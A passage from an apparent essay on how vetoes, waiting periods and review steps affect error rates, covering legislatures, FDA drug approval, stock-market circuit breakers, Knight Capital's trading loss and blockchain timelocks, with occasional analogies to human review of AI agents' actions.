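Much of the evidence on haste is based on treating early amendments as signs that the original law was faulty. That is sometimes right, as when Indiana had to restore its social services agency. But a parliament may also amend a sound law because it has changed its mind, a new party has taken office or the economy has collapsed. Brenner and Fazekas found that the rate at which laws were first amended was about 4% lower for each extra percentage point of economic growth, so some amendments are presumably responses to events.

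Coders for the Hungarian index read 1,000 amendments and classed only about 3% as purely cosmetic, such as renaming a ministry. Cosmetic changes therefore cause few false alarms, but the other 97% didn't necessarily correct mistakes, because raising a tax from 17% to 25% also counts as a substantive change.

Early amendment, as a measure of error, also misses mistakes that stay in law because someone benefits from them. In 2025 Mississippi's Senate opposed abolishing the state's income tax, but typos in its own bill had the effect of abolishing it, as the columnist Geoff Pender describes. The House, which wanted abolition, passed the flawed text. Those who gain from an error have no reason to correct it, and they can keep it in force if they have a veto. A law that is harder to amend will therefore look better by this measure, whatever its quality.

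An invented example shows how hard these problems can make it to interpret amendment counts. Suppose 10% of laws contain a serious error, parliament corrects half of those within a year, and it also amends 3% of sound laws for other reasons. It will then amend 7.7% of all laws within a year, close to the Hungarian figure before 2010. The share could rise to 26%, as it did in 2011, if errors became about five times as common, so that half of all laws were faulty, or if parliament began to amend 23% of its sound laws with no increase in errors. An increase in errors on that scale seems unlikely, so at least part of the Hungarian rise was probably political.

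A fast parliament can also correct its errors sooner. In the same example, if parliament fixed every error within a year instead of half of them, the share of laws amended would rise from 7.7% to 12.7%, even though people would live under faulty laws for less time. Whether deciding and repairing quickly is better depends on how much damage the faulty version does in the meantime. A misprinted filing date may do none, while a wrongly drafted eligibility rule could leave people without medical treatment.

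Early amendment is therefore a reasonable warning sign, especially within one country over a period when its politics hardly changed, but it is a poor way to compare a dominant government with a weak one. Researchers could improve the measure considerably by reading a sample of amendments and separating corrections from policy changes. This work would be tedious but feasible, since McLeay and colleagues did something similar when they sorted bills by the reason for their urgency.

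### The missing causal evidence

In all these records, somebody chose which bills to rush. Governments rush bills that are trivial, popular or urgent, and also bills they don't want examined. Any of these reasons can affect how often a law later needs amending. To measure the effect of speed itself, researchers need bills that moved faster or slower for reasons unrelated to their content.

*Late budgets* finds that US states passed 23% of their budgets late between 1988 and 2007, mainly because of divided government and changing economic conditions. Other researchers have compared states where elections narrowly produced divided government with states that narrowly avoided it. Luck largely decides very close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be similar, and the comparison gives good evidence that divided government causes late budgets. A similar study could compare drafting errors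 in the two groups, but it would not show whether any improvement came from the extra time or from the opposing party's scrutiny.

Researchers might be able to separate the two by studying a change in the rules. If a parliament started requiring, say, ten days between a bill's final text and the last vote, without giving any committee new powers, they could compare corrections before and after the change with those in a similar parliament that kept its old rules. They could do the same where a parliament hired more drafting lawyers but kept the same timetable. Lewallen's result on funding comes closest to this, but Congress changed those budgets gradually over most of the period, while much else in American politics was also changing.

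The records also provide little evidence about very short waits. The Hungarian comparison is between 41 days and roughly two months, and the American one concerns an extra 60 days. Brenner and Fazekas's method assumes that going from one day to two has the same proportional effect as going from 100 days to 200, which may be far from true. A legislator can read a 300-page bill that arrives three days before the vote, but not one that arrives an hour before. New Zealand's single-sitting laws would be the best place to look for such an effect, but nobody has yet compared their later corrections with those of similar bills that went through a committee.

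## When vetoes and delay only obstruct

Some of the laws New Zealand passed in a hurry were meant only to correct earlier laws. Correcting a mistake requires a new decision, so anything that slows new decisions normally slows corrections too.

### Repairs need approval too

Vetoes protect some mistakes much better than others. In the parental-leave example, the Liberals want 4 months of leave, Labour wants 5 and the upper house wants 7. Suppose they agree on 4 months, but a clerk writes 6 by mistake. The upper house prefers 6 to 4, so it blocks the correction, and a figure that nobody negotiated stays in force. If the clerk had written 10, all three would have voted for a cut. Vetoes therefore preserve a moderate error that suits someone who holds a veto, as with the typos in Mississippi's tax bill, but not an error that hurts everyone.

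Extra signatures cause less trouble here. Take the earlier reviewers, who approve 90% of good actions and 20% of bad ones. A single reviewer lets through 20% of bad actions and then wrongly refuses 10% of the repairs, so 2% of bad actions pass and stay in force. Requiring two signatures raises the share of repairs refused to 19%, but only 4% of bad actions get through, so about 0.8% pass and stay in force.

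A waiting period can easily do more harm than good. Suppose staff normally repair a bad action after r days, and a wait of w days applies to everything, including repairs. A mistake that survives the wait then does damage for r + w days instead of r, so the wait reduces total damage only if it catches more than w / (r + w) of the mistakes. A two-day wait has to catch more than half of them if repairs take two days, but only more than one in eleven if repairs take 20 days.

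Corrections could be allowed to skip the delay. This is easy to allow when a correction only restores the exact previous version, but harder when it needs new text or new code. In at least one case, a delay built into software held up the repair of a fault in that same software.

### When the status quo gets worse

A law can also fail without anyone changing it. The US federal minimum wage last rose in 2009, to $7.25 an hour, and by 2025 inflation had cut its buying power by about a third. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, calls this policy drift, meaning that a policy's effects change while its rules stay much the same. Opponents can weaken a policy without winning a vote if they can stop others from updating it.

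Hacker's example is a clause in a 1974 US law on pensions and other workplace benefits. Until then the states regulated private health insurance, and most plans pooled the medical risks of many firms, so firms with healthy workers helped pay for firms with sick ones. The clause, which almost nobody noticed at the time, exempted any health plan that an employer financed directly from state regulation. Firms rushed to set up such plans, and states that later tried to help the growing number of uninsured people could not regulate them. Employers only had to stop Congress from revising the clause to keep this arrangement, and they did so fairly easily.

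Blocking formal change may also push it somewhere less visible. The US government gives tax breaks for workplace benefits but lets employers decide what to offer and to whom. Employers cut coverage for lower-paid workers without a vote in Congress. Similarly, a company's old rule that AI agents may use "approved tools" could stay in force while staff connect the agents to increasingly powerful tools.

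Drift has a limit. Suppose the parental-leave law pays a fixed sum, worth 5 months' wages at first, and inflation erodes it. Nothing can pass while the sum is worth more than 4 months, because the Liberals are glad to see it fall. Below 4, all three veto players want an increase, but when the sum is worth 3.5 months the Liberals will accept at most 4.5, and they will agree to 5 only once it is worth less than 3. The law can eventually be repaired, but the party that wants the least leave decides when.

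Galvin and Hacker are somewhat more hopeful. They studied drift in US labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance, and argue that the disruption it causes creates new interests and alliances that respond, sometimes with major reforms. Hacker also warns against assuming that every policy should keep up with social change. Someone who never wanted a minimum wage, for example, may think it right that inflation is slowly reducing its value.

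### Vetoes for sale

A veto is valuable even to someone who doesn't object to the proposal. Michael Munger, reviewing Tsebelis's book for the Independent Institute, compares a veto to a financial option because its holder can trade the right to block for favours.

*Political Structure and Economic Policy* (Cox and McCubbins, 2000) describes two main ways in which democracies fail. They can be unable to decide or to keep to a consistent policy, or they can give special interests too much influence. *Political Institutions and the Determinants of Public Policy* (Haggard and McCubbins) explains how vetoes contribute to the second failure. Each veto player can demand a subsidy, a tax exemption or a local project in return for agreeing. The more veto players there are with different interests, the more a broad policy turns into a bundle of private favours.

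Sometimes the demands block the policy altogether. Suppose a railway would be worth $10 million more than it costs, and three landowners must all agree to it. If each holds out for $3 million, the railway gets built and the public keeps $1 million of the gain. If each holds out for $4 million, their demands exceed the gain, so the railway isn't built and all of them lose out.

Haggard and McCubbins also give the counterargument that favours may be the cheapest way to get many parties to agree, and that a port in one district can benefit the whole country. That is a fair defence of paying the landowners, but not of their veto as a safeguard, because the payment doesn't make the railway any safer.

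The liberum veto in Poland-Lithuania is the extreme case. From 1652 a single deputy could end a session of the parliament, the Sejm, and void everything it had passed. About 150 sessions took place between 1573 and 1763, and roughly a third passed no laws. Under Augustus III, who reigned for the last thirty of those years, only one session succeeded. Rich nobles and foreign powers, including Russia and Prussia, paid deputies to break up sessions that might have strengthened the state. Poland's neighbours took nearly a third of its territory in 1772 and the last of it in 1795.

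The nobles regarded the veto as essential to their liberty. Munger doubts that a weak government is the worst thing that can happen to a country, but Poland is a poor example for that argument, since the nobles lost their state. Still, the unanimity rule probably could not have ruined the country by itself. The Sejm had worked by consensus for generations before 1652, and nobles could also form a "confederation", whose sessions decided by majority. Reformers used such a session to abolish the veto in 1791.

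When laws required unanimity, a foreign ambassador could stop one by bribing a single deputy, whereas under majority rule he would have had to bribe about half of them. Similarly, if five reviewers must all approve a security repair, an attacker can keep the flaw open by compromising just one of them, although pushing through a harmful action would require compromising all five.

### Four governments in the Asian financial crisis

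Removing vetoes also has a drawback. Cox and McCubbins, as Haggard and McCubbins summarise them, describe a trade-off between decisiveness, the ability to make policy decisions, and resoluteness, the ability to stick to them. A ruler who faces no vetoes can easily cancel a promise, so investors have little reason to believe it.

*Institutions and Investors* (MacIntyre, 2001) applied this idea to the financial crisis of 1997–98, when investors pulled their money out of Southeast Asia. MacIntyre argues that the risk to investors follows a U-shaped curve. It is high when there are very few veto players, because policy is unstable, and when there are very many, because the government can't adjust policy.

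| Country | Veto players | Main policy problem | Loss of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 1 (the president) | Sudden reversals | Extreme |
| Malaysia | 1 (the ruling party's leaders) | Sudden reversals | Severe |
| Philippines | 3 | Some delay | Mildest of the four |
| Thailand | At least 6 | Paralysis | Severe |

Thailand had 91 finance companies, many of which had lent heavily to a failing property market. In March 1997 the finance minister and the central bank governor gave the ten weakest companies sixty days to raise more capital. Senior members of the governing coalition who had interests in some of the ten blocked the plan. The central bank then lent the companies large sums to keep them operating while it was spending its reserves to support the currency.

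In late June a new finance minister suspended sixteen companies. Chart Pattana, the second-largest party in the coalition, kept them from being closed or forced to merge. By late July, emergency loans to the sixteen had reached about 10% of the country's GDP. The government suspended another 42 companies in August, but in October the head of the committee examining their rescue plans resigned, complaining of being undercut from inside the government. The prime minister resigned in November.

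MacIntyre counts every Thai party's veto, although the parties barely differed in ideology and Tsebelis's absorption rule might suggest that most of the vetoes were redundant. He counts them all because each party had a reason to invent a distinct position and demand something in return for giving it up. Shared goals therefore make a veto redundant only if its holder isn't using it to bargain.

The Philippines had plenty of friction, but not on the actions it needed most urgently. President Ramos needed Congress's consent to spend more than the approved budget but not to spend less, so he could order a 25% cut in departments' non-staff spending. Thai finance ministers, by contrast, had to bargain with the whole cabinet over each cut. The Philippine central bank could also tighten many banking rules without a new law. An income tax reform that did need Congress repeatedly missed its target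 dates before passing in December 1997.

Indonesia had the opposite problem from Thailand. In 1997 President Suharto postponed a group of large construction projects, then allowed fifteen of them to go ahead days after agreeing to a rescue by the International Monetary Fund.

MacIntyre accepts that four cases can't prove much. The Philippines had returned to international capital markets only in 1993 and had less short-term foreign debt than Thailand, so it may simply have had less money to lose. But the magazine *Euromoney* had rated the Philippines the weakest of the four in 1996, and Malaysia suffered badly without Thailand's short-term debt problem.

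Larger studies give mixed support. *Political influences on the costs of banking crises in emerging market economies* (Angkinand Prabha and Willett, 2008) found that both too few and too many veto players were associated with costlier banking crises. *Political Institutions and Economic Performance* (Hicken, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2005) compared growth in 44 countries before and after the currency collapses of 1997–98. It found no similarly clear role for vetoes, but countries recovered better when their leaders depended on a larger share of the population to stay in power. Hicken and colleagues suggest that accountable leaders find ways around obstacles, and that in a severe crisis every veto player may prefer change to the status quo.

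Vetoes may also help before a crisis begins. Meyer (2020) studied 111 developing and emerging economies from 1990 to 2012 and found that more veto players indirectly made banking crises less likely. These results can all be true because preventing a crisis, limiting its cost and recovering from it are different tasks.

### Drugs approved too soon and too late

US drug approval is a rare case in which researchers have estimated both the harm from approving dangerous or useless drugs and the harm from refusing or delaying good ones. A company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so a wrongful refusal or a slow review leaves patients without a good drug.

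Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund extra reviewers, and in return the FDA has aimed to decide on applications by set deadlines. The targets are ten months for most drugs and six for priority ones, according to KFF Health News in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) examined whether the deadlines caused mistakes. Approvals bunched up in the last two months before a deadline, and drugs approved in those months had 5.5 times the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, about 10% of those approved just before a deadline would be. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 27.8 times the odds. FDA staff replied that the data contained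 errors and that the link was no longer statistically significant after they corrected them. In a further analysis in 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

Even if Carpenter is right, the finding doesn't show that slower reviews are safer, because the comparison group included drugs approved well before their deadlines. It suggests that reviewers make worse decisions when they rush to finish, which is a problem with hard deadlines more than with speed.

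The economist Tomas Philipson and co-authors (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under the new system brought benefits equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs the FDA approved and later withdrew cost at most 56,000 years. On these figures, the faster system did at least two and a half times as much good as harm. But their method of converting economic gains into years of life is rough, and some harmful drugs are never withdrawn. The fees also paid for more reviewers, so the FDA could decide sooner without examining each drug less carefully.

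How strict the FDA should be also depends on the disease. Trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed that error against rejecting a drug that does work, based on how much harm each disease does. They concluded that the best figure would be about 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and hard to treat, and below 2% for prostate cancer.

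### Procedure in the US government

Proposals probably spend much of their review time in a queue. Bagley (2019), a law professor, argues in *The Procedure Fetish* that US agencies have accumulated so many required steps that they struggle to act at all. Each step may be reasonable on its own, but the same few managers have to oversee them all, so work piles up. The delay gives opponents time to lobby, and an election may end the project before the agency finishes.

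One bottleneck is the White House office that reviews significant regulations. About four dozen employees handle between 415 and 831 agency actions a year. The office is supposed to finish each review within 90 or 120 days, but a former Environmental Protection Agency official reports that many rules stay there far longer, some for years. Cass Sunstein, who used to run the office, replies that such delays usually mean important points still need discussion.

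Agencies also face the courts, where about one in three legal challenges to their actions succeeds. They therefore spend time making their rules lawsuit-proof, and avoid or weaken some useful ones. But an agency can stop enforcing a rule with almost no risk of losing in court. Bagley therefore thinks procedure favours people who want less regulation, even though it formally applies to both sides.

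Jason and Susan Webb Yackee challenge the idea that procedure has paralysed agencies. They counted federal regulations over several decades and found that agencies issued many of them fairly quickly. Bagley replies that they counted mostly everyday rules, while the complaint is about major ones. Bagley seems right about this, but also concedes that procedure has benefits and that nobody has good evidence on what most procedures achieve. Bagley's article makes a much stronger case that procedures are slow than that they are useless.

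The evidence on building permits has the same gap. The White House Council on Environmental Quality examined 1,276 environmental impact statements, the longest kind of federal environmental review, from 2010 to 2018. They took an average of 4.5 years, with a median of 3.5. In 2023 Congress set a two-year limit, and by 2024 the median was a little over two years. Some of that improvement may not be real, because an agency can do much of the work before the review officially begins.

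Lawsuits can add years more. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting, studied environmental review cases that reached federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them, and on average a case ended 4.2 years after the review it challenged. A check that is right one time in five can still be worthwhile if the benefit of stopping a bad project is more than four times the harm of delaying a sound one. But the projects in the cases agencies lost may not have been bad, since an agency can lose because its paperwork was incomplete.

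### Timing rules that break a deadlock

A delay can help people agree. In *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules*, Fagan (2016) discusses "sunrise" rules, which postpone a law's effects. Lawmakers who would reject a painful reform that starts today may accept one that starts later.

Fagan also describes laws that take effect only if a particular event occurs. Suppose one group wants a carbon tax because it expects dangerous warming, and another opposes the tax because it expects no such warming. They could pass a tax that begins only if the average annual temperature rises 1.2 degrees above its pre-industrial level. Each group could vote for it while expecting to be proved right. An AI review committee could similarly agree to let an agent send refunds by itself once reviewers have checked 1,000 of its decisions and overruled fewer than five.

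Such a deal may be triggered too late to prevent irreversible harm. In 2024 the temperature was already about 1.5 degrees above the pre-industrial level, so Fagan's tax would now be in force, but some of the warming it was meant to prevent would have happened. The losing side may also try to repeal the law just before it takes effect. The deal is credible only if repeal is difficult, so this way out of a deadlock still needs some vetoes.

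### Signs that a delay is useful

An organisation can often tell from its own records whether a delay is protecting anyone. The simplest sign is whether proposals change while they wait. If reviewers regularly find faults that are then fixed, the delay is doing some good. If almost all proposals come out unchanged, the delay may be doing nothing, though the prospect of a review might still deter people from proposing bad actions.

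Another useful comparison is between how long a proposal waited and how long somebody spent examining it. A request that waits nine days for twenty minutes of reading spends most of that time in a queue. Adding reviewers would shorten the wait without weakening the check, as it did at the FDA when drug companies' fees paid for more of them.

A reviewer's reason for objecting often becomes clear when she drops the objection. If she drops it after the proposer fixes a fault, she was probably protecting against that fault, but if she drops it in return for a bigger budget, she was selling her veto. People who profit from the delay itself, like the Thai politicians with interests in failing finance companies, deserve extra suspicion, although they may still have found a real problem.

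Fagan's conditional laws suggest a further test: whether a manager who says that an AI agent isn't reliable enough can say what results would change her mind. If she rejects every threshold, her objection is probably about something else, such as her staff's jobs. That may be a legitimate reason for a veto, but more evidence about the agent's reliability won't resolve her objection.

None of these signs can show how many bad proposals a delay deters. To find out, a company could let randomly chosen teams skip the wait on low-risk, reversible actions for a few months, and see whether their proposals get worse. Exempting individual actions at random would be a weaker test, because people who know that most actions still face a review, but not which ones are exempt, may stay careful with all of them.

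## Built-in delays where machines already act

Stock exchanges and blockchains already let programs act without human approval, and both have added delays to those actions. The delays range from millionths of a second to several days, and some have failed expensively.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied trading records for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. They also quoted the official timeline from two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

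At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts at first, but then sold as the price fell. Volume rose to nearly eight times its earlier level, which made the program sell faster.

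By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1%, and buyers' waiting orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange then automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011), but no trades went through. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so the recovery didn't depend on anyone switching it off.

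A five-second trading pause is too short for a person to work out what is wrong with a market. Other programs presumably used the pause to send buy orders at the new low price. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more pauses like it, because a pause makes traders prepare for a common reopening instead of racing each other. One event can't prove that the pause ended the fall, though, since the price might have turned then anyway.

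The pause also covered only the E-mini. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Some shares sold for a penny. The stock exchanges had a rule for halting the whole market if the Dow Jones index fell 10%, but it fell only about 9%, and a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m. wouldn't have triggered a halt anyway.

### Trading halts since 2010

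In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any share whose price moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. According to the SEC, exchanges began phasing in a more refined system, called limit up-limit down, in April 2013. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a US government guide for investors, explains that each share may trade only within a band around its average price over the past five minutes, for example 5% either side. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

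The price band blocks a one-penny trade immediately, without anyone having to notice it. The 15-second wait gives other programs a chance to buy when buyers are briefly scarce. Only the five-minute stop is long enough for a person to check the news and decide what the share is worth.

Exchanges also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Finding suitable thresholds took decades, according to the exchange's own account in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021). The original 1988 rules used a fixed number of index points, so they became stricter as share prices rose. In October 1997 a fall of only 4.5% halted trading, although the market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945.

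The current rules halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The stock exchanges' systems promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds, but CME staff had to stop the related futures by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

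On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital made millions of unwanted trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a routine software update.

Knight used eight servers to send orders to exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of them and missed the eighth, which still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned this function on. Knight had also moved the counter that stopped the function once an order was complete, and had never retested the function. So when 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept buying and selling without limit, making more than 4 million trades.

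Senior staff at Knight noticed the growing positions when the market opened. But their monitoring screen lagged in heavy trading, didn't display the limits and couldn't stop orders. The account where the trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, which Knight hadn't connected to any automatic stop. The account ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion, so at the average rate the positions grew, it would have passed its limit in about a second.

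Staff then tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They suspected the new code and, before they had diagnosed the problem, removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. This set off the old function on those servers too and made the damage worse. Staff could have turned everything off without a diagnosis, but Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system.

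Knight also had time to prevent the loss. From 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts and staff didn't usually read them. A longer wait before the opening probably wouldn't have helped.

Having a second technician check the installation might have helped more. Knight didn't require this, and the SEC thinks it could have prevented the whole event. If a check cost $500 in staff time and caught this kind of mistake half the time, it would pay for itself as long as at least one update in 460,000 went this badly. The check had to happen before the market opened, because after that only an automatic limit could have acted fast enough.

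### China's four-day circuit breaker

Chinese regulators introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after a steep fall in share prices the previous summer. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day. Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that the index hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day. It hit the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. and the 7% limit at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit them at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so the market was open for less than 15 minutes that day. Regulators suspended the rule from the next morning.

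The two limits were probably too close together. Once the market reopened after a 5% fall, anyone who wanted to sell knew that a further drop of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. Much the same thing had happened in the US in October 1997, when the market reopened after its first halt, kept falling and closed early. US exchanges concluded that having the two triggers so close together, and the threat of closing for the day, may have added to the selling.

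The 5% limit may also have been too tight for such a volatile market. Hui Chen, a finance professor quoted in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, argues that a halt should respond to signs that a market has stopped working properly, and that the size of a price fall is a poor guide to this. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, by Kim, Suardi and Zhao, finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and made prices slower to reflect what investors knew.

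### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

If traders sell early because they fear a halt, they push prices down and help cause it. Economists call this the magnet effect. Jian and colleagues looked for it in second-by-second records of Chinese index futures. As the index approached a limit, prices were no more likely to fall, and ordinary volatility stayed about the same. But sudden price jumps became more likely, and demand for immediate trades rose. They found no such link with jumps in a period without the halt rule, when the index moved far enough that the rule would have stopped trading. But the rule lasted only four trading days, so they had very little data from when it was in force.

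*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models investors who demand a lower price for shares that they may soon be unable to sell. Its predictions broadly matched American E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020. As the market got closer to a halt, volatility and trading volume rose and large falls became more likely. This pattern may not be due to the prospect of a halt alone, because the market gets closer to a halt by falling, and large falls make traders nervous even when no halt is in prospect.

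The New York Stock Exchange disagrees that its limits attract selling. It points out that after each halt in March 2020 the index fell further, to between 8% and 12% below the previous close, but never reached the 13% limit. This evidence is weak because it covers only four days and can't show whether selling sped up before the index reached 7%. The exchange was also asking the SEC to make the rule permanent.

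Some traders probably do rush to trade before a halt, and they have more reason to when it will last until the next day than when it will last 15 minutes. Outside markets too, any rule that slows actions above a known threshold encourages people to act just before they reach it, or to stay just below it. A company that holds payments over $10,000 for a day should expect more payments of $9,900.

### Prices after a halt

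The evidence on what happens after trading resumes is mixed. *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) probably has the strongest design. It covers the 500 most valuable companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange each year from 2014 to 2021. The exchange pauses trading in a share when its price is about to move by more than a fixed number of yen, so the same percentage move can pause one share but not another, depending on their prices. This let Kasahara and Yamada separate the effect of a pause from the effect of the price move that caused it.

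Tokyo's pauses made later trading calmer. Order records suggest this was because other traders entered orders in the opposite direction during a pause. The typical pause lasted three minutes. On 13 March 2020, orders for Toyota shares would have produced an opening price of 5,850 yen at 9:00 a.m. The exchange delayed the opening for nine minutes while more orders arrived, and the shares opened at 5,926 yen. The pauses helped less with volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling, which is when a pause seems most necessary.

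Other researchers have reached different results. *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) studies the pauses that US exchanges introduced after the Flash Crash. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) covers 10,000 shares and other instruments in the European Union. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* examines the US halts of March 2020, and *NASDAQ Trading Halts* covers halts for company news.

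| Halts | Price swings afterwards | Ease of trading afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Single shares, Tokyo | Smaller | Better |
| Shares and other instruments, EU | Smaller | Worse |
| Single shares, Nasdaq after 2010 | Larger | Worse |
| All US shares, March 2020 | Larger at first | Worse at first |
| Nasdaq news halts, 5 minutes of quotes before reopening | More than 9 times normal | Worse |
| Nasdaq news halts, 90 minutes of quotes the next day | Much smaller increase | No clear change |

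Hautsch and Horvath compared trading before and after the new rules, so Kasahara and Yamada suspect that the result partly reflects other changes in the market. The news halts also differed in more than length, since some kinds of news may be more likely to keep a share closed overnight. Still, the difference between five-minute and 90-minute halts is large, and it fits the idea that a halt is most useful when traders can see each other's offers before they have to trade. The halts in March 2020 also brought in more buyers for the shares that had fallen hardest, even though prices swung more at first.

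### Delays too short for people

Some exchanges use delays too short for a person to notice. The US exchange IEX sends incoming orders through about 38 miles of coiled optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds, or 0.00035 seconds.

The delay protects investors from trading at out-of-date prices. Suppose buyers on other exchanges offer $10.00 for a share and sellers ask $10.02, and an investor has an order on IEX to buy at the midpoint, $10.01. Prices elsewhere then drop by two cents. Without the delay, a fast trader who saw this first could sell to the investor at $10.01, although the midpoint is now $9.99. But the fast trader's order has to travel through the coil, while IEX updates the investor's price without the delay, so the investor is offering $9.99 by the time the order arrives.

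Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose a different solution. Most exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive, so being a millionth of a second faster can decide who gets a trade. One company spent about $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip by three thousandths of a second. They found that traders closed price gaps between the E-mini futures contract and a matching fund much faster in 2011 than in 2005, but that the profit from each gap had barely changed.

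One proposal is for exchanges to collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. If ten traders spot the same out-of-date offer, their orders arrive in the same batch and they have to compete on price. A tiny speed advantage would then matter only if it got an order in just before the batch closed.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill later used London Stock Exchange records to estimate what such races cost. Races typically lasted 5 to 10 microseconds and made up about a fifth of trading volume. They calculated that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by about 17%, but no exchange had tried it. The effects of actual delays depend on their design. Edwin Hu, an SEC economist, found no sign that the market worked worse after IEX became a full exchange in 2016. But *The Value of a Millisecond*, a study of the Canadian exchange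 TSX Alpha, found that its delay, which some orders could avoid, helped traders there while raising costs for the rest of the market.

IEX's coil and batch auctions work by affecting the order in which programs act, with no reviewer involved. Neither gives anyone time to reconsider, and neither would have caught Knight's mistake. The optimal-wait formula doesn't apply to them because it assumes that someone may find a fault during the wait.

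### Timelocks on blockchains

A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers, and it can store programs that hold and move money. In many projects, people who own the project's tokens vote on changes to its program. If they approve a change, the program carries it out automatically, so no bank or clerk can refuse an obviously fraudulent instruction.

Many blockchain projects use a timelock, which holds approved code in a public queue for a fixed period, often two days, before it can run. During that time anyone can read the code, and some projects let a trusted group cancel it. Users who dislike the change, including small depositors who could never win a vote, can also withdraw their money before it takes effect, without needing anyone's agreement.

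Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar, lost about $180 million in April 2022. Votes on proposals normally lasted about a week, but an emergency rule let a two-thirds majority approve and run a proposal immediately once it was a day old. An attacker submitted a hostile proposal, waited a day, and then took out a flash loan of about $1 billion, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. Within that transaction, the attacker used the loan to buy more than two thirds of the votes, approved and ran the proposal, collected the project's funds and repaid the loan.

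Beanstalk's one-day wait came at the wrong time. It ended before the attacker had enough votes to pass anything, and the theft immediately followed the vote. A timelock after the vote would have given people time to notice the planned theft. A simpler rule, counting only votes from people who had held their tokens since the previous day, would have blocked the attack without anyone having to notice it, because nobody can keep a flash loan overnight.

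Compound, a lending project, had the opposite problem, because its built-in delay held up a repair. In September 2021 an update passed a vote of token holders and a two-day timelock without anyone stopping it. The update contained a small coding error that let some users collect far more reward tokens than they were due. People noticed soon after it took effect, but nobody could switch the rewards off. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said any change needed a seven-day process. Users kept collecting tokens, and a few days later someone triggered a routine function, open to anyone, that sent the faulty program more tokens to give away. The repair took effect more than a week after the error.

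The wait failed to catch the mistake and then delayed the repair. If a repair takes one day to write and seven to approve, the earlier formula for waits that also apply to repairs implies that a process like Compound's reduces total damage only if it catches more than seven out of eight mistakes, which few review processes do.

A thief exploited Beanstalk's fast route, and Compound lost money while it waited because it didn't have one. One solution is a fast route that can only stop payments. A thief could use it to freeze payments but not to steal them, and someone at Compound could have used it to freeze the rewards within hours while the repair went through the usual delay. Whoever holds this power could misuse it to keep honest users from their money, so a freeze should probably expire after a few days unless the voters renew it.

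### The Bybit theft

In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in digital currency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea. Bybit had kept the money in a wallet that required several people to sign each transaction, and they signed the one that transferred the money to the thieves.

The thieves had tampered with the web page the signers used, so it showed a routine transfer. The transaction the signers approved gave the thieves control of the wallet. The signers also used separate signing devices, but these showed the transaction mainly as a string of code that a person couldn't easily interpret, so each signer was in effect approving the description on the web page.

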